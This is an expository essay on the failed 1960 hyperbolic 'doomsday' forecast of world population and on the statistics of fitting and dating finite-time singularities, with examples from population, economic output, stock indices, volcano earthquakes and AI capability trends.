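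People who checked the forecast in its first decades therefore had reason to be impressed. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). Population was above the formula's value in both years.

According to MacEachern, population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, has population still ahead in 1994. Rounding may explain the difference. With k at its fitted value of 0.990, the formula gives 5.64 billion for the start of 1994, but rounding k to 1 lowers this to 5.45 billion, enough to delay the crossing by two or three years.

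Comparing population sizes hid an earlier change in the growth rate. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula's rate for that year was 1.6%, so population was growing faster than the formula predicted. The formula's rate then rose to 2.1% in 1980 and over 25% in 2023, but the actual rate in 2023 was about 0.9%, according to Al Bayan. Population stayed above the formula's prediction for years after its growth rate fell below the formula's, because the earlier excess took time to disappear.

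The years when world population passed round numbers show the change. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives 1927 for two billion, 1974 for four billion, 1987 for five billion and 2022 for eight billion. The last column below gives the date when a straight line through the reciprocals of the population at the start and end of each period reaches zero.

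| Period | Population (billions) | Actual growth per year | Formula's growth per year | Zero crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1974 | 2 to 4 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2021 |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2039 |
| 1987–2022 | 5 to 8 | 1.3% | 6% | 2080 |

If growth were truly hyperbolic, the date at which the extrapolated reciprocal of population reaches zero would stay the same. By 1987 that date had already moved 18 years later, although population was still above the formula's prediction. Someone plotting the reciprocal that year could have seen that the acceleration was weakening, about six years before population fell below the prediction.

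### Why the growth rate stopped rising

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote the growth rate as births minus deaths, then replaced the difference with a single term that rises without limit as population grows. But births and deaths behave very differently. In Popular Science, the economic demographer Dean Spears explains that the population boomed because better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs helped more children survive, not because people had many more children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen also credits cheap, calorie-rich crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize.

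A fall in deaths can raise the growth rate only for a while, because the growth rate can never exceed the birth rate, even if nobody dies. The growth rate was therefore bound to stop rising unless people had more and more children. Instead they had fewer, partly because families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Popular Science also attributes the decline to the move to cities, where children are an expense and no longer extra farm workers, and to education, paid work and contraception for women.

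According to MacEachern, annual births per head are now slightly less than half what they were in 1960. This is very close to what von Foerster and colleagues recommended. They calculated that stopping population growth would require halving the birth rate, to an average of just over two children per family. They expected this to take deliberate control by a "peoplo-stat", but the worldwide fall happened without one. Some governments used coercion, including China with its one-child policy and India with forced sterilisation in the 1970s. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without either policy.

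The birth rate has halved, but the population is still growing because death rates have also fallen. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as IBTimes UK reports. Cuthbertson (2026), in *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here’s why*, gives 2084 as the peak year. The UN then expects a slight decline by 2100.

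Demographers' long-range projections have also missed, though by much less. *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population*, a 1973 article in Scientific American, includes an extrapolation in which population levels off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. The world had almost reached that size by 2026, and the UN now expects almost two billion more. The Illinois formula, however, implied that population would pass 8.4 billion in about 2005.

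### What the 1960 fit got right and wrong

The formula described the past well, using only three constants to capture how the growth rate of world population had risen with its size. It was also a better guide to the next forty years than a constant growth rate. Cohen wrote in Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

The three researchers were also right that food would not limit population growth, at least on the scale many people feared in 1960. They argued that technology had kept pace with population for about a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. Population has nearly tripled since 1960 without a general famine.

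The worst mistake in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" was to treat the extrapolation as short. The paper describes it as going only 4% beyond the last observation, because 69 years is about 4% of the time since Christ. Measured in population, however, the extrapolation is very long. The formula's population doubles a little less than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, more than three times between 1958 and 2020, and infinitely many times before the singularity date. The data contained no evidence about how a population of ten or twenty billion would grow.

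The margin of ±5.50 years measures how precisely the estimates locate the date if population follows the formula all the way. It does not include the chance that people start having fewer children. A reader who took the margin as a prediction would have expected the trend to end between 2021 and 2032, but the growth rate had stopped rising by 1963.

The mechanism was at best incomplete. Cooperation and technology probably helped population grow by reducing deaths, but they eventually also gave people reasons and means to have smaller families. The relation between population and its growth rate, which had been positive for centuries, then became negative. A more precise fit to the earlier data would not have revealed this, but data on births and deaths might have, because they would have shown that growth was accelerating mainly because the death rate was falling, and that it could not fall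 much further.

Some of the coverage in November 2026 got the type of growth wrong. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) attributes the forecast to exponential growth, which could not have produced the date. The forecast failed because the growth rate stopped increasing, and even a constant growth rate would have made it fail.

### A reciprocal that turns before zero

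Yakovenko returned to the question with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Von Foerster and his colleagues had described two thousand years of population growth with one hyperbola. Yakovenko needs several stages to describe the longer record, and the simple hyperbola fits only the period after about 1700.

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE he finds slow exponential growth, at about 0.036% a year. At that rate, population grows by a factor of 2.7 every 2,800 years. The paper's main text and fits use this figure, but its abstract prints 2,080. After 3000 BCE the growth rate begins to rise, and population follows the equation for partly self-reinforcing growth. The growth rate in this equation has a constant part and a part that rises with population. The two parts are equal at 390 million people, which the curve reaches in 1191. If this stage had continued, the world would now have about 800 million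 people and the singularity date would be 3130.

From around 1693 the population follows a much steeper curve than before, and its yearly increase becomes about four times as large. From 1800 the reciprocal of the new curve is almost a straight line, which crosses zero in 2030. Yakovenko reads this as broadly supporting the 1960 result, which gave a date only a few years earlier, in 2026.

He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In his account, fuel made population growth possible, and more people burned more fuel. Between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by about 17.7 parts per million for every additional billion people. This close correlation is consistent with his account but cannot prove it, because many other things also increased during industrialisation, including the medical and sanitary improvements that Spears emphasises.

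After 2000 the reciprocal no longer falls fast enough to reach zero in 2030. Yakovenko therefore replaces the straight line with a curve that approaches zero and then turns back:

1/N = √((t* − t)² + w²) / C

C is the constant of the hyperbola, 263 billion person-years, and w is 32 years. Long before t*, w has little effect and the reciprocal of the population is nearly a straight line. At t*, in 2030, the reciprocal reaches its minimum of w/C, so the population peaks at C/w, or 8.23 billion people, instead of becoming infinite.

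The year 2030 depends on this choice of curve. Since the modified reciprocal always lies above the straight line, the line must pass below the data for the curve to fit them. Yakovenko acknowledges that this shifts the date earlier. As a result, his hyperbola reaches two billion in 1911 and five billion in 1980, which is 16 and 7 years too early, while the 1960 formula is only 6 and 3 years late. Because the zero crossing in 2030 comes from a joint fit with the later slowdown, it is weaker independent confirmation of the 1960 formula's date than the small difference between the two dates suggests.

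Data up to 2000 are consistent with a wide range of dates. Yakovenko cites an earlier study by Johansen and Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. All three dates allow a decent fit up to 2000. Yakovenko rejects 2040 and 2050 because his modified curve cannot match the data after 2000 with those dates, but a different modification might match them.

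The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a formula in which the yearly increase in population peaks at t* and the population itself levels off without declining. He first expected that peak around 2007 and later moved it to 2000. Yakovenko objects that neither date agrees with a reciprocal line that crosses zero in 2030. This is a reasonable objection to Kapitza's formula, but it does not show that population must fall after 2030. Yakovenko's curve falls as fast as it rose because its equation is symmetrical about t*. It gives 5.82 billion for 2062, the same as for 1998, and no data from before the peak can test the predicted decline.

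Yakovenko's predicted peak of 8.23 billion people is already in doubt. The World Bank series he uses stood at 8.062 billion in 2023, and at the growth rate of about 0.9% reported for that year, it would pass 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. Popular Science put the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026. Yakovenko's curve has growth slowing to about 0.4% a year in 2026 and to zero in 2030. He still presents the peak as close in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, a page last updated in February 2026.

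Yakovenko allows for a delay of a decade or two, and notes that a peak in 2030 is roughly compatible with the UN's low scenario from 2022. The UN has also moved its main projection closer to his. In 2022 it expected population to stay at its peak until 2100, and in 2024 it expected a decline to begin in the 2080s. The two still differ widely in 2062, when Yakovenko's curve has fallen to 5.82 billion and the UN's main projection is still rising towards 10.3 billion.

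## Fitting the line and putting a margin of error on the date

In *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (2016), Nielsen fitted a straight line to the reciprocals of world population from AD 1000 to 1950. The line crosses zero in 2056, 29 years after the date von Foerster and his colleagues calculated and far outside their margin of ±5.5 years. The two studies used different population estimates and different years. But even with the same data, the date depends on how forecasters fit the curve, and the margin of error depends on what they assume about errors in the data.

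### Four ways to fit a hyperbola

The usual method is least squares, as in the 1960 fit, but a forecaster can measure the gaps between the curve and the data in several ways:

- A plain straight line through the reciprocals assumes that errors in 1/x are the same size at every date. This suits data in which someone measured the reciprocal directly, such as the waiting time between events, with constant accuracy.
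- A weighted line through the reciprocals counts some gaps more heavily than others. The forecaster can choose the weights to match almost any pattern of errors.
- A curve fitted to the raw values assumes that errors in x are the same size at every date, such as ten million people in both AD 1000 and 1950. This suits an instrument with a fixed accuracy.
- A curve fitted to the logarithms assumes that errors are the same percentage of x at every date. For historical estimates of population or output, this is usually the most realistic of the simple assumptions.

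The choice affects where the curve fits well. The LessWrong post *hyperbolic model fits metr capabilities estimate worse than* compares fits to the time horizons of AI models, as measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A curve fitted to the logarithms of these data follows the small early values closely and misses the large recent ones by more.

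### How old data dominate a plain line

A small error δ in x changes the reciprocal by about δ/x². If errors are a constant fraction p of x, then δ = px and the reciprocal changes by about p/x. The error in the reciprocal is therefore largest where x is smallest, which in a growing series means the oldest data.

The 1960 formula gives a population of about 187 million in AD 1000, with a reciprocal of 5.35 × 10⁻⁹. A 7% error, the typical gap between the formula and the population estimates, shifts that reciprocal by about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is about the same as the entire reciprocal for 1958, when the formula gives 2.7 billion people. In a plain straight-line fit to the reciprocals, an ordinary error in the medieval estimate counts as much as the difference between 2.7 billion people and an infinite population, whose reciprocal is zero.

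The estimate for AD 1 is a more extreme case, lying 75% above Nielsen's hyperbola. The gap between the reciprocals is about eight times the reciprocal for 1950. Nielsen attributes the gap to a real peak in population around AD 1, and his fit starts in AD 1000. A plain line fitted to data that included this point would depend heavily on it.

Biochemists had the same problem when they measured how fast an enzyme works by plotting the reciprocal of the reaction rate against the reciprocal of the concentration, which turns a curve into a straight line. *Parameter Reliability and Understanding Enzyme Function* calls this the least accurate of the graphical methods, because taking reciprocals distorts the errors. It quotes earlier critics, Dowd and Riggs, who suspected that the plot was popular because it gives "what seems to be a good fit even when the experimental data are poor".

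A data set in *renz*, a paper on software for enzyme analysis, shows how large the distortion can be. The measured rates run from 3 to 181 micromolar per minute. An unweighted line through the double reciprocals puts the enzyme's maximum rate at about 340, nearly twice the highest measured rate. The slowest reactions largely determine this line because their reciprocals are by far the largest. Weighting each point by the square of its rate lowers the estimate to about 190.

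### Choosing the weights

Least squares works best when each squared gap is weighted by one divided by the variance of that data point. The variance is the square of the standard error, which is the typical size of the error. If every x has the same percentage error p, its reciprocal has a standard error of p/x and a variance of p²/x². The weight is therefore x²/p², which is proportional to x² because p is the same for every point.

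| Errors in x | Standard error of 1/x is proportional to | Weight for the line | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to x² | 1 | 1 | plain line |
| Constant percentage | 1/x | x² | curve fitted to logarithms |
| Random variation in counts | 1/x^1.5 | x³ | Poisson fit |
| Constant size | 1/x² | x⁴ | curve fitted to raw values |

Fitting a plain line, as in the first row, assumes that errors in x are proportional to x². The percentage error then grows with x, so the estimate for 1950 would have to be proportionally much worse than the one for AD 1000. Usually the older estimates have the larger percentage errors, and they should then have even less weight than x² gives them.

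The effect on the date can be large. Suppose a population follows a simple hyperbola with a singularity in 2026, and a forecaster has estimates for AD 1000, 1500, 1800, 1900 and 1950. Four of the estimates are exact and one is 10% too high. The table gives the singularity date from each kind of fit.

| Fit | AD 1000 estimate too high | 1950 estimate too high |
|---|---|---|
| Plain line | 2047 | 2023 |
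| Line weighted by x², or logarithms | 2031 | 2019 |
| Raw values | 2026 | 2014 |

With a plain line, the medieval error delays the date by 21 years. Fitting the raw values almost removes that effect, but an error in the latest figure then moves the date by 12 years. Since every method is sensitive to some errors, the weights should limit the influence of the figures most likely to be wrong.

The forecaster has only the measured values of x, and using them to set the weights gives overestimates too much influence. With 7% errors, this makes the fitted reciprocals only about 0.5% too low, but with 30% errors they are about 8% too low. The forecaster can correct this by fitting the line once, recalculating the weights from the fitted values, and repeating both steps until the date stops changing.

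Counts need separate treatment. If earthquakes occur independently, the number in a day follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, argue that ordinary least squares on such counts gives invalid and possibly misleading statistics. They instead use maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the observed earthquakes most probable. But *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) cites a later study in which a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, described the event rates better than a Poisson distribution. Forecasters should therefore check how their own data spread around the curve before choosing weights.

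### Why the margin is lopsided

The date at which a line reaches zero is minus its intercept divided by its slope. Both estimates are uncertain, and dividing by an uncertain slope gives the date a lopsided margin of error.

Suppose a line fitted to measurements from years 0 to 50 has a value of 0.075 ± 0.002 in year 25 and a slope of −0.001 ± 0.0002 a year, where the margins are one standard error. The line reaches zero 75 years after year 25, in year 100. If the true slope is two standard errors steeper, at −0.0014, the date is year 79. If it is two standard errors shallower, at −0.0006, the date is year 150. Slope errors of the same size therefore make the date either 21 years earlier or 50 years later.

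Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, includes the error in the height as well. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains the method in general terms. For a line, the method tests every candidate date and keeps those at which the fitted line is close enough to zero. Let d be the number of years from year 25 to the candidate date. The line's height there is 0.075 − 0.001d, and its standard error is √(0.002² + 0.0002²d²). This formula works because year 25 is the average date of the measurements, where errors in height and slope are uncorrelated. For a weighted line, the forecaster should measure d from the weighted average date.

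The limits are the dates at which the height is exactly two standard errors from zero:

(0.075 − 0.001d)² = 4 × (0.002² + 0.0002²d²)

Multiplying by a million and collecting terms gives

0.84d² − 150d + 5,609 = 0

The solutions are d = 53.3 and d = 125.3, so the interval runs from about year 78 to year 150. With plenty of data, two standard errors correspond to a confidence level of about 95%.

The delta method, the usual approximation, gives a symmetrical interval. It combines the 20% error in the slope with the 2.7% error in the height to get a 20.2% error in the 75 years, or about 15 years. Two standard errors then give an interval from year 70 to year 130. This interval includes early dates that are unlikely given the data and omits twenty years of later dates that are consistent with the data.

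GraphPad's *Why is the 95% confidence interval of the X intercept* explains the asymmetry with a picture. The confidence band around a fitted line is narrowest in the middle of the data and widens on both sides. The interval for the date is the part of the zero axis inside the band. The lower edge of the band falls more steeply than the upper edge, so it reaches zero soon after the data end, while the upper edge reaches it much later.

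Small data sets have wider margins of error. Under Student's t-distribution, a 95% interval from only five points needs 3.18 standard errors instead of two. The interval in the example would then run from year 70 to year 232.

### When there is no latest date

If the standard error of the slope were 0.0005, the slope would be only two standard errors from zero. The d² terms in Fieller's equation would cancel, leaving a single limit at year 62. The data would rule out earlier dates but set no upper limit, because they would also be just compatible with a reciprocal that is not falling.

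With an even larger standard error, the interval also includes dates in the distant past. These come from upward-sloping lines, which describe a shrinking quantity. Franz calls this the "unbounded/exclusive" case because the method excludes only a limited range of dates. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) proves that a simple drawing gives the same three outcomes as Fieller's formula: a finite interval, a set that excludes only a limited range, or a set that excludes nothing.

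Franz cites proofs that intervals with no end are sometimes unavoidable, because any method that always produces a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Such methods include the delta method and the standard bootstrap, which recalculates the date from many random resamplings of the data. The statistician Thomas Lumley, in *confidence interval or error of x intercept of a linear regression* (2009), calls the delta method "REALLY BAD" unless the denominator is well away from zero. He adds that near zero "nothing really works", since even Fieller's valid intervals are less informative than users might hope.

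Selective reporting makes the problem worse. If forecasters publish a singularity date only when its interval is finite, the published intervals can contain the true date much less than 95% of the time, because the method's 95% success rate also includes the unpublished intervals that had no upper limit.

### The exponent and the date

The calculations so far assume a simple hyperbola, but fitting the 1960 formula, N = K/τ^k, also requires estimating k, which makes the date much less certain. The growth rate is k/τ, so a larger k with a later date can give nearly the same growth rate over much of the record.

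The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* includes an app for adjusting the 1960 formula by hand, and suggests that a date around 2100 with k = 1.17 also gives "a reasonably nice fit". The post judges this fit by eye. Calculation shows that, with a suitable K, the 2100 curve stays within about 7% of the original from the time of Christ to 1900. The original curve typically differs from its own data by the same amount, so the later date can look acceptable. The curves separate only in the twentieth century. By 1958 the 2100 curve is 23% lower, so recent figures provide most of the evidence against it.

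Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call the direct fit "highly degenerate" because many combinations of constants gave typical errors that differed by at most a few per cent, too little to choose between them. When they let the date and exponent vary together, population data up to 1998 gave a singularity in 2078 with k at about 1.9. Adding oscillations around the curve gave two solutions, 2056 with k at 1.4 and 2079 with k at 1.7.

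METR's time horizons show the same trade-off over a much shorter period. The LessWrong post *hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits metr* fits curves with different exponents k to the raw values. The singularity date is 6 November 2025 for k = 1 and moves about six months later with each increase of 1 in k, reaching 11 December 2027 for k = 5. The dates for k = 1 and k = 2 have already passed.

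The fit kept improving until k reached 40, where the feedback exponent is only 0.025 and the curve is almost exponential. But the post's author preferred a k of no more than 3, partly because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The date therefore came mainly from an assumption from outside the data. A forecaster who fixes k should explain why and show the dates that other plausible values would give.

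### Tracing the fit over candidate dates

A single best date hides these alternatives. A better approach is to try a whole range of dates:

1. Fix a candidate singularity date.
2. Refit every other constant, including k if it is unknown, and record the weighted sum of squared errors.
3. Repeat for later and earlier dates, and plot the error against the date.
4. Keep every date whose error is not significantly above the minimum.

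Statisticians call this a profile likelihood. For a line with known weights, it gives the same interval as Fieller's method, but it also works for curves with more constants. With 24 independent data points and three fitted constants, the 95% interval includes every date for which the sum of squared errors is no more than about 21% above its minimum. At that limit the typical error is about 10% higher, so the differences of a few per cent that Johansen and Sornette found were too small to exclude any of their solutions.

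The shape of the plot matters as much as its lowest point. A narrow valley means the data determine the date well. If the error falls as the date gets later and never rises again, the data put no upper limit on the date. When k is free, this happens because a very late date with a very large k gives an almost exponential curve.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from 2026, applies this test to five series related to AI. Each hyperbola has an adjustable constant added, so a very late singularity date makes the curve almost straight. For four of the series, the fit did not peak at any finite date, and the "best" date was the latest one the search allowed. One of those four had only two data points, so a curve with any singularity date fitted it perfectly.

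Of the five series, only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI gave a best-fitting date, in 2034. Removing that series moved the combined date to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series left it unchanged. The countdown on the page therefore measures growing interest among researchers, and the other four series don't support its date.

Tracing is especially useful for complicated formulas. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette, 2016) applies it to a model of financial bubbles that has seven parameters, including the date the bubble ends. Earlier least-squares fits gave unstable dates, partly because the error had many local minima where a search could get stuck. Refitting the other six parameters at each date removes most of these minima. When several remain, the researchers treat them as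 separate scenarios and compare how likely each one makes the data.

Filimonov and colleagues also correct a weakness of the ordinary profile likelihood, which treats the best value of every other parameter as though it were known. They adjust the likelihood for uncertainty in those values and get an interval for the date, where earlier work on the model had given a single estimate.

### Errors that persist from year to year

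All these margins assume that the error in one data point is independent of the error in the next, which is often false in long historical series. Johansen and Sornette note that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression model. If the model's estimate for 1600 is too high, its estimate for 1650 is probably too high as well, so the second figure adds little new information.

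Interpolated data can make the margin of error misleadingly narrow. Suppose a series has one real estimate per century and someone fills in the years between with a smooth curve. The series now has a hundred times as many points, so a standard fitting program will print a margin about ten times narrower, although the added points contain no new information about the past.

Real data points are usually somewhere between independent and complete duplicates. If each year's error has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous year's, a long series carries about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent points, so the standard errors should be three times as large. In the example with a singularity in year 100, the slope would be −0.001 ± 0.0006, and the interval that ran from year 78 to year 150 would have no upper limit.

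Cumulative totals have the same fault, because each total includes all the earlier ones. An unusually active week of earthquakes raises every later point on the curve. Bell and colleagues therefore reject any regression on cumulative data, which earlier volcano studies had used. Fitting the number of new events in each period avoids this source of correlation.

Plotting the remaining errors in date order can reveal whether they are correlated. Correlated errors form long runs above or below the curve instead of switching irregularly between the two, as independent errors do. Bell and colleagues found small runs like this before two underground intrusions of magma at Kilauea in Hawaii and an eruption of Etna in Sicily. They also checked whether about one point in twenty fell outside the 95% band. Far more did before Kilauea's 1983 eruption, and they concluded that no forecast based on those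 fits would have been valid.

Such runs may mean that the curve has the wrong shape, or that growth wanders around its trend. A model can include the second possibility directly, as Roodman's random-growth model does for economic history. *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (Bevilacqua, Pitman and colleagues, 2018) does so for the accelerating signals that precede volcanic eruptions. In its model, random disturbances push the signal away from the standard curve, and the signal then drifts back. The model produces a full probability distribution for the date, so a user can find a worst case at any chosen level of confidence. On historical records of warning signals, the method's forecasts were better than those from ordinary regression.

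## How the choice of quantity moves the date

Even with perfect data, a forecaster can get different dates from the same process by plotting different quantities. In the example hyperbola, x is 20 in year 50 and becomes infinite in year 100. Its square and square root become infinite in the same year, because neither can grow without limit unless x does. But a straight line that continues the year-50 trend of 1/x² reaches zero in year 75, and one that continues the trend of 1/√x reaches zero in year 150.

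### Powers, baselines and ceilings

Squaring a quantity doubles its growth rate. When x grows by 2% a year, x² grows by about 4% (1.02 × 1.02 ≈ 1.04) and √x by about 1%. A straight line that continues the latest trend in a quantity's reciprocal reaches zero after a time equal to one divided by the quantity's growth rate. The line therefore reaches zero in 1/0.04 = 25 years for x² and 1/0.01 = 100 years for √x.

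Both dates are wrong because extrapolating the reciprocal along a straight line is correct only when the feedback exponent is 1. The exponent is ½ for x² and 2 for √x, and with those values the formula τ = 1/(εg) gives 50 years for both.

The table shows six quantities in year 50. All of them become infinite in year 100.

| Quantity | Value | Growth rate | Zero crossing of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
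| x | 20 | 2% | year 100 |
| x² | 400 | 4% | year 75 |
| √x | 4.5 | 1% | year 150 |
| x − 10 | 10 | 4% | year 75 |
| x + 10 | 30 | 1.3% | year 125 |
| ln x | 3.0 | 0.67% | year 200 |

Subtracting a baseline also makes the zero crossing earlier. Subtracting 10, the value in year 0, halves the size but leaves the yearly gain at 0.4, so the growth rate doubles. Forecasters subtract a baseline whenever they measure the increase since a starting year or rescale a series so that its lowest value is zero.

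Subtracting a baseline from x affects the projected date less as x grows. In year 90, when x is 100, the line extrapolated from the reciprocal of x − 10 reaches zero in year 99, one year before the true date. Raising x to a power, however, always distorts the time left by the same proportion. The line for x² gives half the true time left, so in year 90 it reaches zero in year 95. If the line is redrawn every year, the projected date moves six months later each time.

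Another problem with logarithms is that changing the units of x adds a constant to its logarithm, which works like a baseline. If the forecaster counts in thousandths, an x of 20 becomes 20,000, its logarithm becomes 9.9, and the line takes 495 years to reach zero instead of 150.

A percentage score can't become infinite. Suppose a score rises from 40% to 50% in a year. Written as fractions, the scores have reciprocals of 2.5 and 2. A line through them reaches 1, a perfect score, two years after the second score and zero two years after that, but the reciprocal can't fall below 1.

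The same performance can still have a singularity date on another scale. If the share of failed tasks falls in a straight line from 20% to 10% over four years, the number of tasks per failure rises from 5 to 10. If the trend continues for another four years, the score reaches 100% and the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite. Ord gives a similar example with the average time between failures, and compares it to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how something is measured. He adds that METR's time horizon could become infinite in much the same way, without the AI system matching people at everything.

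### Population and output

Fits to two closely related quantities, world population and world output, show how much the power matters. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov (2012) fitted both a simple hyperbola, C/(t* − t), and its inverse-square version, C/(t* − t)², to each quantity. They used economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for AD 1 to 1973. The table gives the singularity date from each curve, with the share of the variation it accounts for in brackets.

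| Quantity | Simple hyperbola | Inverse square |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 2014 (99.91%) | 2065 (99.63%) |
| World output | 1987 (99.56%) | 2005 (99.86%) |

The simple hyperbola fits population better, and the inverse square fits output better. The singularity date for output is 2005.56, which Korotayev and Malkov convert to Saturday, 23 July 2005, following the 1960 article's example.

The time left after 1973 more than doubles when the power changes from one to two, rising from 14 to 33 years for output and from 41 to 92 years for population. Each of the four curves accounts for more than 99.5% of the variation, so the best is hard to pick out by eye, but their dates span 78 years. Such high percentages are normal for series that rise so steeply, because any curve with a similar late rise will match most of the variation. By comparison, Taagepera (2014) reports that the population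 studies of 1958 to 1979 gave dates between 2005 and 2027.

Korotayev and Malkov were describing a pattern that they thought had ended in the early 1970s, so they did not offer 2005 as a forecast of when world output would become infinite.

Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, explains why output should follow the inverse square. He starts with Kremer's assumptions that technology limits how many people the world can support and that a larger population contains more inventors. If population grows from 10 million to 100 million, technology must have improved about tenfold to support it. There are also ten times as many inventors, so the yearly gains in technology and population are each about a hundred times as large. Population therefore follows a simple hyperbola.

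Output is population multiplied by output per head. Korotayev divides output per head into the minimum people need to survive and a surplus above it, and finds that this surplus per head has been roughly proportional to population. The total surplus is therefore roughly proportional to population squared.

Under this theory, every measure of the economy has the same singularity date as population, but straight-line extrapolations of their reciprocals reach zero at widely different dates. Suppose population is 50 years from its singularity and half of all output is surplus.

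| Quantity | Growth rate | Time to the line's zero crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2% | 50 years |
| Surplus per head | 2% | 50 years |
| Output per head | 1% | 100 years |
| Total output | 3% | 33 years |
| Total surplus | 4% | 25 years |

Output per head gives a late date because it includes the survival minimum, which doesn't grow. Total output is nearly proportional to population while people are poor and nearly proportional to population squared once they are rich, so no single power of population fits all of history. This may partly explain why the best dates for population and output, 2014 and 2005, are more than eight years apart when the theory requires them to coincide.

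Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, find the same two powers in population data up to 2020 and output data up to 2018, so the powers are better supported than either singularity date.

### A shared date for people and shares

Johansen and Sornette made a stronger claim about different quantities, concluding that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They used UN population figures, the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, and six stock indices. The longest index was the Dow Jones index of American shares, in a version extended back to 1790.

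Their formula for population adds waves to a curve with a singularity:

x(t) = A + (t* − t)^β · [B + C · cos(ω · ln(t* − t) + φ)]

The exponent β is negative, so x becomes infinite at t*. The cosine produces waves that get shorter as t* approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. Adding the waves reduced the typical error to about a quarter of the plain curve's. But the formula has seven adjustable constants, and the main population series has only 18 points.

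Johansen and Sornette found the margin of ten years by refitting the formula to eight versions of the population series, leaving out early or late points or adding a new one. Seven versions gave dates from 2043 to 2062. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave 2034, and they excluded it because it disagreed with the others. The versions share most of their points, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty.

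The date also moved later as the series got longer. Data ending in 1970 gave 2034, 1980 and 1990 both gave 2043, 1998 gave 2056, and 1999 gave 2062. The predicted singularity was always between 53 and 64 years after the last observation. The pattern would be similar if growth had stopped accelerating, because a constant growth rate keeps the zero crossing the same number of years ahead.

The economic evidence for 2052 is weaker still. Johansen and Sornette tested world output only with preset dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060, rather than estimating a date from the data, and found the fit satisfactory. Of the six stock indices, only the Dow Jones and the S&P gave reliable results when the date was free to vary. Fits without waves gave dates of 2068 and 2067 for those two indices.

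A more elaborate formula for the Dow Jones gave 2053, the date closest to 2052. A fit giving 2046 had an error less than 0.01% larger, and one giving 2067 had an error only 0.3% larger. Johansen and Sornette had already discarded most of the candidate fits because the constants in those fits were outside the ranges found in earlier studies of crashes.

The two singularities also differ in what becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette fitted population directly but took the logarithm of output and share prices, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. The population formula gives an infinite number of people at the singularity. In the Dow Jones formula, the exponent is positive (0.39), so the logarithm reaches a finite value of about 25 in 2053, which corresponds to an index of roughly 80 billion, and only the index's growth rate becomes infinite.

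Taking logarithms doesn't remove inflation from an index in current dollars. A rise in the price level becomes an addition to the logarithm, so the logarithm still grows faster when inflation increases. Johansen and Sornette report that subtracting a constant 4% for inflation doesn't change their general result, but they consider the corrected numbers unreliable because American inflation has varied so much.

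They had a theoretical reason to expect a common date. In one of their models, population is constant while technology, A, and capital, K, feed each other:

dA/dt = bA^θ · K^β and dK/dt = aA^(1−α) · K^α

Here β is the effect of capital on research, not the exponent in the wave formula. If θ is 0.8, β is 0.4 and α is ⅓, neither technology nor capital would have a singularity if the other stayed constant. When both grow, they do, because θ + β is more than 1. Technology then grows as 1/τ^8 and capital as 1/τ^6.5. Fifty years before the singularity, a straight line through each quantity's reciprocal would reach zero in about 6 years for technology and 8 for capital.

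Quantities that drive one another can share a singularity date. If population, output and share prices all belong to one system, similar dates for all three are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones.

For earlier years, the Dow Jones fit put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and at 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. Johansen and Sornette knew that the population growth rate had peaked around 1970. They argued that real systems round off a singularity before reaching it, and took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun. This makes their hypothesis hard to refute, since they count both continued acceleration and its end as support.

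### Milestones of evolution and history

Some forecasters extrapolate the pace of events instead of the size of a quantity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the time between major events in evolution and history and showed it shrinking towards the present. One of his graphs used the physicist Theodore Modis's list of 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a list of 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

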